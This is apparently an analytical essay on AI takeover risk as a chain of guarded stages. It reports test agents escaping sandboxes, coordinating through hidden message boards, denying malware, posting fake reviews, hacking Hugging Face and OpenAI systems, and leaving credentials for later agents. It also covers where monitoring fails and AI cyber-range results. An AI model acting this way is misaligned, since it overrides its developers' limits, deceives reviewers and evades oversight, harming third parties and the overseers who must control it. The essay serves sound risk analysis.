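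People outside AISI were the first to defend against the agent. A maintainer of the project refused to accept the code, and a member of the public who suspected that it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment built for such code. Neither could stop the agent. After somebody warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to post a supposedly independent review in its own favour, as shown in a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces.

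AISI's own monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and within about an hour AISI had ended the campaign by stopping all the runs and isolating the machines. The response was fast, but the agents had been taking such actions since 25 July. The monitoring covered AISI's network in general, and nobody had built anything to watch this test as it ran.

Nineteen failures don't show that such actions rarely work. If each one had an independent 10% chance of success, all nineteen would still fail about 14% of the time. Most of the failures also came from a single sustained effort by one agent, so they are weaker evidence than nineteen separate attempts would be. AISI judged that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

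A failed attempt could help the next one. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In the formula, s can rise after a failure even if the agent that failed is no longer running.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI had a more serious incident that month, and its staff had noticed parts of it long before they ended it. The company was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many of their tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and used a shared software service to leave messages for each other. Some of them eventually broke into Hugging Face, a platform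 where developers share AI models and data.

The chronology comes from OpenAI's technical report and from the company's summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | One OpenAI team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know how significant this was |
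| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | An alarm alerted OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, blocked the known flaw and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Found another way out and started a new message board | OpenAI had just restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its servers | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
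| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Another alarm led OpenAI to stop the test and discover its link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI's staff therefore detected the agents three times before the break-in without ending the campaign. They repaired the service after the third detection, but this closed only one route. The agents still had the same tasks and habit of looking for ways around obstacles, and they were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

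Hugging Face did better at detection. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, reports that the company used AI to pick out the attack from its routine alerts. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to help because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used a model it ran on its own computers.

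Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. That removed the agents from its network, but Hugging Face couldn't turn them off, and they went on to attack OpenAI's systems for several more days. It isn't clear that detection ended the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers whom OpenAI invited to investigate, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that activity fell after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't determine.

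They also found that, of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Human conspirators seldom volunteer to get caught for the sake of information, but a group of cooperating copies may be harmed very little by losing one member.

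But every copy eventually shared the consequences, including those that had never visited the message board. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down the research model and its relatives and locked away their weights, the files that contain a trained model. On 29 July it found one more version still running. The shutdown didn't apply to other companies' models, and Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during tests.

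These agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over. OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scoring, and their conspicuous activity crashed the service they depended on. The incident therefore probably overstates how easily people would notice an AI that was trying to hide. It probably also overstates how often an AI in ordinary use would try something like this, because OpenAI had removed many of its usual safeguards for the test. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer.

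### From detection to response

For d to be high, defenders have to detect the attacker and then stop it for good. Suppose s is 1% and defenders detect half of all attempts. If every detection ended the campaign, the attacker would have a 2% chance of eventually succeeding. At the same detection rate, if only one detection in ten ended the campaign, that chance would be 17%.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into two steps. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by cutting it off from the computers, networks, power, factories or robots it needs. Threat neutralisation then removes the danger, for instance by finding any dormant copies the AI has left behind. If people lift containment before neutralising the threat, the AI can operate freely again.

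This is roughly what happened at OpenAI in early July. Taking the service offline contained the agents, but restarting the tests with the same models released them again. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give themselves administrator access.

Gruetzemacher recommends an automatic, easily reset circuit breaker for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow. It would work like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. For an AI that is deliberately resisting control, Gruetzemacher instead recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, each of which stays in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

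The mildest measures affect at most a single data centre. The next level restricts computing and networks more widely. The most extreme shuts down power and production, which could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for when humanity is about to lose control.

The more harm a response would do, the surer people need to be that a threat is real before they act. Intervening makes sense if the probability of a real threat, multiplied by the harm that intervening would prevent, is greater than the harm that intervening would cause. If a pause would cause a thousandth of the harm it would prevent, any probability above 0.1% is enough. If the response would cause half as much harm as it would prevent, the probability must be above 50%. An AI that kept its intentions ambiguous until only the most harmful measures would work could therefore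 escape a response even after people had begun to suspect it.

There may also be a point after which no response works. Gruetzemacher separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible, and argues that only preparation helps with the latter. One example of preparation is fitting energy infrastructure with physical shutdown controls that only people can operate. In the formula, d falls to zero once an AI has passed that point, however visible the AI is.

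OpenAI has changed its procedures to make a response more likely. AI monitors now read agents' reasoning and alert staff to dangerous behaviour. The company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This rule would have mattered on 19 July, when five and a half hours passed between the alarm and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm.

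OpenAI also says that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring after learning of this incident, and the new monitoring might miss a different kind of misbehaviour. Staff had also decided to let the test run after an alarm went off on 27 June, and the 30-minute rule addresses that mistake more directly than better monitoring does.

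Other developers' monitoring also has gaps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a trial in which Anthropic's monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight of the attacks all ten times and missed 20 of them all ten times.

That unevenness matters more than the average. Suppose s is 1%, and d is 38% for half of all attackers and zero for the other half, an average of 19%. If d were 19% for everyone, attackers would succeed 5% of the time. With the uneven figures, they succeed about 51% of the time, because attackers whose methods the monitoring can't detect can keep trying until they succeed.

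Stopping an advanced AI after an alarm is also harder than turning off a single machine, because such systems run on many computers at once. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a research group, proposed that advanced chips should work only with a valid authorisation, which would let people cut off an AI's computing power. The group expected that existing versions of this mechanism would need to be made harder to bypass, and that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate.

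### One system after another

Even if developers permanently stop a dangerous model, they or their competitors will build another. Each new system may be fairly unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because several things would have to go wrong. But humanity has to avoid catastrophe with every system, so the risk accumulates.

One version of this argument lists four conditions for a catastrophe from the first AI system with general human-level abilities. The system must have goals that could give it a reason to take over, its developers must fail to align it, it must get access to real-world resources, and it must be powerful enough to succeed. With illustrative probabilities of 35%, 25%, 75% and 80%, each assuming the earlier conditions hold, the chance of catastrophe is about 5%. Much more pessimistic probabilities of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95% give 45%, so even then the first system would more likely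 than not be safe. The argument still puts the total risk from all systems at about 25% using the more optimistic probabilities.

The total risk across successive systems depends on how quickly people get better at managing it. If every system had the same independent 5% risk, the total would reach about 40% after ten systems and 64% after twenty. If the risk started at 5% and fell by a fifth with each new system, the total would level off at around 22%, or at about 10% if the risk halved each time. Better alignment methods and help from trustworthy AI might reduce each system's risk in this way, while greater capability and less careful developers would increase it.

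The systems' risks are also correlated, which limits the total risk. For example, there might be a 10% chance that alignment is so hard that each system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 90% chance that it is easy enough for every system to be safe. The first system's risk is still 5%, but the total cannot exceed 10% however many systems are built, because every system is safe in the other 90% of cases.

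If this is right, a safety method that works on today's models is useful mainly if it keeps working on stronger ones. Limiting how many organisations can build those stronger models would also help, because it would reduce the number of attempts and keep out some of the least careful developers.

### Warning shots and the first critical try

A failed attempt might make later ones less likely to succeed, if people learn from it. Writers on AI risk call such an event a warning shot. Others object that humanity will have only one "first critical try" at setting the goals of an AI powerful enough to take over, since a mistake could be final. They argue that nobody can rehearse for this safely, because every earlier test involves an AI that couldn't have succeeded.

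Carlsmith accepts part of it. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* points out that people can still learn from failures that don't destroy them, such as an AI takeover attempt that they detect. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised on similar problems with less at stake. The main question is whether weaker AI systems resemble stronger ones closely enough for that kind of practice.

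A weak system that wants power and understands its situation has a good reason to behave well, because an attempt would probably fail and expose it. If it waits until its chance of success per attempt has risen from 1% to 50%, then with d at 19% its chance of eventual success rises from 5% to 72%. Developers would see fewer failed attempts and could take that as a sign of safety.

But an AI may not be able to wait. Gruetzemacher notes that a system that expects its developers to replace it soon may take large risks, particularly if the replacement won't share its goals. The first systems to attempt a takeover are also likely to be ones that overestimate their chances, so they will tend to fail. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that AI abilities are uneven. A system might excel at most of what a takeover requires and fail at something it misjudged. So some warning shots seem likely, though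 they will come mostly from reckless or mistaken systems and may reveal little about patient ones.

People must also recognise the warning and act on it. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that warnings are unlikely to be clear and that there have already been plenty. Its examples include models that cheated on coding problems and one that tried to overwrite its successor.

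The record since late 2025 mostly supports that view. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several events that drew little response. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state hackers had used its model to automate 80–90% of the work in a series of intrusions, and the main reaction in Washington was one hearing that also covered other technologies. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment, but the details were deep inside a 244-page document. An attacker used AI to break into nine Mexican government agencies and stole hundreds of millions of records, but the theft received little press coverage.

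The Hugging Face intrusion got more attention. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", delayed training its most advanced models and tightened its security. On 3 August, leaders of a congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI's chief executive to brief them, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena later that month. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the intrusion got more attention partly because the companies involved had publicly stressed that the incidents were serious.

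People learn from failed attempts less automatically than the phrase "warning shot" implies. OpenAI changed little when its staff noticed the agents in May and June, but it changed a great deal after the agents broke into another company. If developers and governments usually respond to visible damage, a failed attempt that does no damage may have few consequences for the AI, even if someone notices it.

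## Whether different routes share stages that can be guarded

Lessons from one failed attempt help against the next only if the two attempts have something in common. Routes to takeover that have nothing in common each need their own defence, but if every route runs through the same stage, defenders can concentrate on that stage and the number of routes matters much less.

### Paths and cuts

Mathematicians describe this situation as a network in which the points are stages and the paths are routes. An attacker needs one open path from the start to the goal. To prevent this, the defender must block a cut, which is a set of stages that includes at least one from every path. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the number of stages in the smallest cut equals the largest number of paths that share no stage between the start and the goal.

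Suppose an intruder can enter a company's network in three ways, move from there to any of four servers, and go from any server to any of five administrators' accounts. That makes 60 routes, but at most three of them can be entirely separate, because there are only three ways in. The defender can break all 60 by blocking those three entry points. If the company makes everyone go through a single login server, the defender only has to block intruders there.

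Menger's theorem applies to routes in which one step leads to the next. When a route needs several things at once, the smallest cut can be larger than the number of routes that share no steps. A safe that opens with any two of three keys has three routes, and any two of those routes share a key. Guarding one key still isn't enough, because a thief can use the other two.

Security teams use the same idea on real networks. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) studies Active Directory, the Microsoft software that most large companies use to manage accounts and permissions. It quotes Microsoft's John Lambert: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." Defenders who rank flaws one at a time in a list miss how an intruder could combine them.

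One organisation's network in the thesis had 125,444 accounts, computers and other items, with 1,195,432 links between them. Blocking every route from the least privileged accounts to the most privileged would have required removing only eight links. The figure of eight is approximate, because Ngo had to guess how privileged many of the items were, partly from their names.

Making the cut takes more work than removing eight links, because employees need some of the links to do their jobs. In Ngo's simulation, an administrator who looked at one path at a time and chose a link to remove from it needed between 18 and 19 removals on average. New paths also keep appearing. For example, an administrator who signs in to an ordinary computer may leave a password in its memory, where an intruder can find it.

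A cut can also fail because some routes are unknown. In an example from *Methods for Path Set Attribute Calculation in Network Systems* (2026), removing two links breaks all three known paths between two points, but an unlisted fourth path remains. Unforeseen takeover routes can likewise bypass a guarded stage, unless every route needs that stage for some general reason, such as a law of physics.

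If there is only one path, a defender who blocks any stage on it stops the attack, which is the situation the kill chain describes. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) analyses a game in which the defender of a single path should guard the stage closest to the target. A guard there can still stop an intruder who has passed the earlier stages unnoticed.

### Five routes and one shared stage

Suppose an attacker has five routes to its goal, and all of them need the same stage, which the attacker has a 10% chance of passing. If it passes, each route has an independent 20% chance of working, so the chance that at least one works is 67%. The overall chance of success is a tenth of that, or about 7%. Ten more routes of the same kind would raise it only to just under 10%. No number of extra routes could raise it above 10%, because the attacker fails at the shared stage 90% of the time.

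If one of the five routes avoids the shared stage, that route alone gives the attacker a 20% chance of success, and the total chance rises to about 25%.

| Chance of passing the shared stage | All five routes need it | One route avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 34% | 44% |
| 10% | 7% | 25% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 20% |
| 0% | 0% | 20% |

If one open route bypasses the shared stage, even a perfect guard on that stage lowers the total only from 25% to 20%. Halving the odds on the open route would lower it to 15%. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about AI. Blocking an essential step makes one pathway less likely, but analysts have to look for alternatives before they say anything about the overall risk.

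The 10% must also apply to the whole campaign, not just one try, because an attacker that can safely retry after failing at the shared stage is more likely to get past it eventually.

### No material, no bomb

Nuclear terrorism is the clearest real example of a shared stage. Potter quotes Allison's summary, "no nuclear material, no nuclear bomb". A nuclear explosion requires fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

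The Belfer Center's *The Armageddon Test* lists three ways for terrorists to get a bomb: steal one, attack a facility that holds weapons or material, or build their own. Stealing a finished weapon avoids both the work of building one and the security around stores of raw material, so defenders have to guard the weapons as well. Potter criticised Levi for largely ignoring the thousands of small tactical weapons in Russian and American arsenals, some of which lack electronic locks.

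Terrorists could in theory avoid both by producing their own material. Aum Shinrikyo tried this in 1993, planning to mine and enrich uranium in Australia, but failed. Because enrichment is so difficult, nearly every realistic route requires obtaining something governments already hold.

But defenders may have to guard a single shared stage in many places. In 2007 the world had more than 1,700 tons of highly enriched uranium and about 500 tons of separated plutonium, enough for tens of thousands of weapons. More than a dozen countries had enough of that uranium for at least one bomb. A thief needs only one badly guarded store, so the defender's dilemma still applies within that stage.

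Potter explains that it is hard to guard those stores as securely as the gold at Fort Knox, because nobody knows exactly how much material exists and some of it moves frequently between sites. Poor records may also help explain the unreported losses that Allison cited against Mueller. Governments later removed all weapons-usable material from some countries, which left fewer places to guard.

Even if defenders guard a stage that every route to one goal must pass through, attackers may pursue a different goal. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, gave up on nuclear weapons and later released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway.

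### Hostile aims that nobody notices

The earliest stage that different routes to AI takeover might share is the point at which a model acquires aims that conflict with people's and its developer fails to notice. Alignment research is meant to prevent such aims, and safety testing is meant to detect them. Barrett and Baum's six conditions and Carlsmith's both include some version of this stage.

Several routes avoid this stage. Somebody could give an AI hostile aims on purpose, or a developer could notice the problem and keep a profitable model running anyway. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a catastrophe does not require a hostile AI, since it could come from human misuse, careless organisations or competition between developers. Some of those catastrophes would not be takeovers, because people who misuse an AI may stay in control of it. A gradual handover of power would be a takeover,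 though, and it could happen with systems that do what each customer asks.

At present the developers mostly guard this stage themselves. The closest thing to an outside inspection was a pilot by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and explained how they monitored the models.

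This was much more access than outsiders usually get, but the companies could control much of what was published. Any of them could withdraw without the public knowing until it approved its confidential information for publication. They could also remove such information from the report. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement about which removals to contest.

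The United States has no federal framework requiring independent assessment of the risks inside AI companies, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that there is no established way to check a developer's decision about how much risk to accept before a release. Each developer, like each uranium store, is a separate place to guard, and every new model needs a new inspection.

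### Large-scale computing

Another candidate for a shared stage that can be guarded is the computing power that advanced AI needs. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips with uranium. They want governments to track where the most advanced chips are, stop smuggling, and require features that let a chip report its location.

These measures are mainly meant to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They would do less against an AI inside a large company, which already runs on thousands of legally bought chips. Running a finished model also takes far less computing than training it, so chip controls are better at preventing a new system than at stopping an existing one. Kapoor and Narayanan's objection that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium is strongest against chip controls, because businesses everywhere buy AI chips for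 ordinary work, and a dangerous model may need fewer of them as models become more efficient.

Large data centres are easy to find. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to deter one another's most threatening AI projects by being ready to sabotage them, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They focus on governments that seek dominance, but also point out that a state that loses control of its AI endangers all the others. The threat of sabotage could therefore protect against AI takeover too, provided that other states notice in time and the AI still depends on a few large sites.

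Some existing protection comes from rules that have nothing to do with AI. In an older test by UK AISI, the best models could do many of the tasks involved in copying themselves and continuing to run, such as renting suitable computers, but they failed completely at the identity checks that financial companies use. Models have improved a lot since then, and a human accomplice could pass such a check for them.

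### Copies outside the developer's control

If a developer can switch off an AI, the AI has a strong reason to get copies of itself running where the developer can't switch them off. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the internal agents at the companies it assessed in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months and planned another assessment for late 2026.

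If copies got established, it is unclear what would limit their number. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, an earlier METR analysis found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale. The stage before copies get established is therefore especially valuable to guard. Developers guard it with security measures and monitoring, although the monitoring still has gaps, as the trial at Anthropic showed.

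But an AI doesn't need unauthorised copies to do serious harm. OpenAI itself had launched the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* sorts catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment or happen while all of the developer's safety measures are in place. Every catastrophe caused by a developer's model falls into one of these groups, so two guards would together form a complete cut, one by preventing rogue deployments and the other by keeping authorised copies from causing a catastrophe.

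The second guard is much harder to define, because it has to cover everything that people allow an AI to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) suggests narrowing the task by keeping highly advanced systems out of the settings where losing control is most likely. It also recommends testing each system for the setting where it will be used and limiting its effects on its surroundings. An AI that can't operate weapons or power stations has fewer ways to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. But companies and armies decide for themselves how much access to give, and those that give more may gain an advantage over cautious rivals.

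### Power, chips and physical work

An AI needs electricity, replacement parts and somebody or something to do physical work. One of the RAND team's four requirements for extinction is that the AI can operate without human maintenance. Of the candidates for a shared stage, this is the closest to fissile material, because the need is physical and doesn't depend on how the AI gained power.

People disagree about how long an AI could last if it destroyed the society that maintains it. Sceptics point out that power grids would fail within days and that nobody would be making new chips. The usual reply is that chips and solar panels can last for decades, so an AI with a few robots and its own panels could collect more of both from abandoned buildings and slowly rebuild industry. This is reasonable if the AI has working robots and independent power before the collapse, and if the robots can repair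 one another. An AI that acted before it had such robots and power would probably fail when the grid did.

A takeover could also leave society running. People might go on operating power stations because the AI paid them, threatened them, or concealed who was giving the orders. Stalin controlled the Soviet Union even though he could not have run its power stations alone. An AI's dependence on people protects humanity only if enough of them know what is happening and can refuse together. In a gradual handover, they might see no reason to refuse until machines had replaced them.

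This unplanned protection exists because machines can't yet do all of the work, and companies are trying to change that. Gruetzemacher's proposal for shutdown controls that only people can operate would deliberately preserve part of it. Without such controls or something similar, the protection will weaken as power stations, chip factories and repair work need fewer people.

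## How far AI systems get through multi-stage cyberattacks

Researchers can't safely test whether an AI could complete a takeover, but they can test whether it can complete a long attack on a computer network. If having to pass many stages seriously hinders AI systems, these tests should show it. AISI has run the most informative of these tests. No model had finished AISI's main cyber range until April 2026, but by November two models were finishing a much harder one every time.

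### Thirty-two steps in a row

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a small, weakly defended company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The AI model being tested works alone, but AISI gives it access to the network at the start.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result showed little about its ability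 to attack the industrial part.

AISI then tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so the improvement from three completions to six could be partly luck. A model that finished 45% of the time in the long run would finish three or fewer out of ten about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one never did, and this makes a real improvement more likely.

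### Why small gains in reliability matter

If every step is equally hard and the model has a chance p of passing each one, its chance of finishing all 32 is p³². Finishing 30% of the time then requires a p of about 96.3%, and finishing 60% requires about 98.4%.

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of finishing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99% | 72% |
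| 99.5% | 85% |

The two versions of Mythos Preview differ by two percentage points in their success rate per step. That difference is hard to notice on a single step, but it doubles the success rate over the whole chain. A long chain protects very well against an attacker that fails one step in ten, but rather little against one that fails one step in a hundred.

Small changes in the attacker's chance of success at each step can also help defenders, as in the seven-stage example. Cutting that chance from 98.4% to 95% at every step would lower the attacker's chance of finishing from 60% to 19%, but defenders may need a different measure for each step.

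The steps vary in difficulty, and AISI's figures show signs of this. If each step had a 96.3% chance of success and the first failure ended the attempt, Mythos Preview would have averaged about 18 steps across all attempts and about 12 in the seven it didn't finish. It actually averaged 22 across all attempts, so the unfinished ones averaged about 18. The early steps were probably easier than average, and some of the later ones harder.

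Progress can be abrupt when a few hard steps cause most of the failures. In the extreme case, a model always completes 31 steps of a 32-step attack and has a 30% chance of completing the other. If its successor can always complete that step too, the success rate jumps from 30% to 100%, although the models differ in only one skill. A model that regularly fails near the end of a chain may therefore be closer to finishing it than one would expect from its success rate.

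The 96.3% figure may also include steps that the model passed only after failed tries. A model on a range can try something, see at once that it failed, and try something else until it runs out of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. A model that succeeded on only half of its tries, but could try each step five times, would pass each step 97% of the time and finish the chain about 36% of the time. With only one try at each step, it would finish about once in four billion attempts. Much of the model's apparent reliability may come from retrying, which helps only where a failed try has few consequences for the attacker.

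AISI also tracks progress with a large set of shorter hacking tasks. It estimates how long a task can take a human before a model's success rate drops below 80%. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. The tasks are now too easy to measure the best models well. Even with a tight limit on tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours, on every attempt.

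If a model's failures are spread evenly over a task, doubling the length of task it can manage halves its failures per hour of work. Its chance of finishing any particular task then rises to the square root of what it was. A 30% chance becomes 55% after one doubling, 74% after two and 86% after three. At 4.7 months per doubling, three doublings would take about 14 months. A chain of stages that stops most attacks today might therefore stop few of them a year or so later, unless the defenders also improve.

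### A hardened network with no planted route

The Last Ones was an easy target in one respect, because AISI had deliberately left a route for the models to find. AISI left no such route in its next range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range and built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design.

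AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December. AISI had tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol came out only in July. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, so the models may differ less than their scores do.

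GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be below 100% even though it succeeded in all twelve attempts. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. But even 78% would be high for a long chain of steps. If Zero Energy required as many steps as The Last Ones, a 78% success rate would mean passing each step more than 99% of the time.

The models also found attack paths that AISI had not intended to leave, even though experts had tried to identify the ways into Zero Energy and had designed its defences accordingly. An attack tree drawn by the network's designers would have left out those paths. Thesis9's news article *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's account that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do on its ranges before.

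Zero Energy isn't a fair test of a break-in from the internet, because a setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. They still had no passwords or other login details, but their position resembled that of an intruder who already has a foothold. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also began after the break-in, so none of the three ranges measures how reliably a model gets through the earliest phases of the kill chain, such as delivering a harmful file and getting somebody to open it. Real companies make configuration mistakes too, so the unintended opening in Zero Energy is plausible, but it makes the result harder to interpret. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

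Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 points out that this gave the models fewer ways to break in, but also less to search through.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. It found that GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but none of its successful attacks was against a fully hardened one. The two findings are compatible if Zero Energy was less hardened than Irregular's hardest targets, or if success on Zero Energy depended on the extra access.

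AISI ran its tests with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. Those safeguards add a stage for a human criminal, who has to get the model to help before the attack can begin. One way a model can qualify for "Critical", OpenAI's highest category of cyber risk, is by being able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra in that category and released it with tighter restrictions, plus a more permissive version for vetted security specialists. These restrictions deal mainly with what users ask for, but a model with hostile aims of its own would not need a user's request to begin an attack.

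### What happens when defenders respond

The kill-chain argument depends more on defenders noticing the intruder and responding than on the difficulty of each step, and AISI's results are much less informative about the defenders. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no human team to watch the network and respond.

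To see how much difference a responding team could make, suppose that at each of 32 steps the defenders have a small, independent chance of noticing the attacker and stopping it for good.

| Defenders' chance at each step | Attacker that would otherwise finish 60% of the time | Attacker that would otherwise always finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 1% | 43% | 72% |
| 2% | 31% | 52% |
| 5% | 12% | 19% |
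| 10% | 2% | 3% |

If defenders have a 5% chance of stopping an attacker at each step, an attack of about 30 steps succeeds only about one time in five, even if the attacker makes no technical mistakes. The need for many steps can therefore still protect a network after AI systems have mastered each one, as long as somebody responds to the alarms.

But defenders need time to notice an intruder and respond. Intruders in Mandiant's investigations went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. If the chance of discovery were the same every hour, defenders that slow would have about an 8% chance of discovering an intruder during GPT-6 Astra's median run of 42.6 hours, and a 3% chance during GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run was shorter than the five and a half hours between an alarm at OpenAI in July and the first steps to stop the agents.

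That calculation may be too pessimistic, because an agent that works quickly and tries many things is probably easier to detect than a patient human spy. Irregular measured how well AI systems evade detection separately from how well they find and exploit flaws. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws and from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection.

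If an attack required GPT-6 Astra to evade four independent defences, with a 52% chance of evading each, it would evade all four only about 7% of the time. This is some of the best available evidence for the kill-chain view, since evasion has improved least and matters most against defenders who respond. But 52% is an average over different tasks, and the results behind it may be as uneven as those in the trial of Anthropic's monitoring. The comparison also covers only two models, and evasion may improve later as the other skills did.

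Stopping one attacker may not force the next to start from the first step either. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had made against the same target. If an earlier intruder had completed half of the 32 steps and the defenders had not undone them, a model with a 96.3% chance of success at each step would complete the attack 55% of the time, compared with 30% if it started from the first step. The agents in AISI's July incident similarly left accounts behind for later agents.

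So far, the ranges mainly show that the steps of an attack are no longer hard enough to offer much protection against the best models. They don't measure how well a good security team would do against those models. RAND and AISI both want future tests to include active defenders.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Real attacks involve defenders, but information about these attacks is less complete. The best-documented case is the Chinese state campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The hackers used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

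People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, such as whether to move from exploring a network to attacking it, and which data to take. The figure of 80–90% therefore overstates Claude's independence, because the rest of the intrusion depended on those few decisions.

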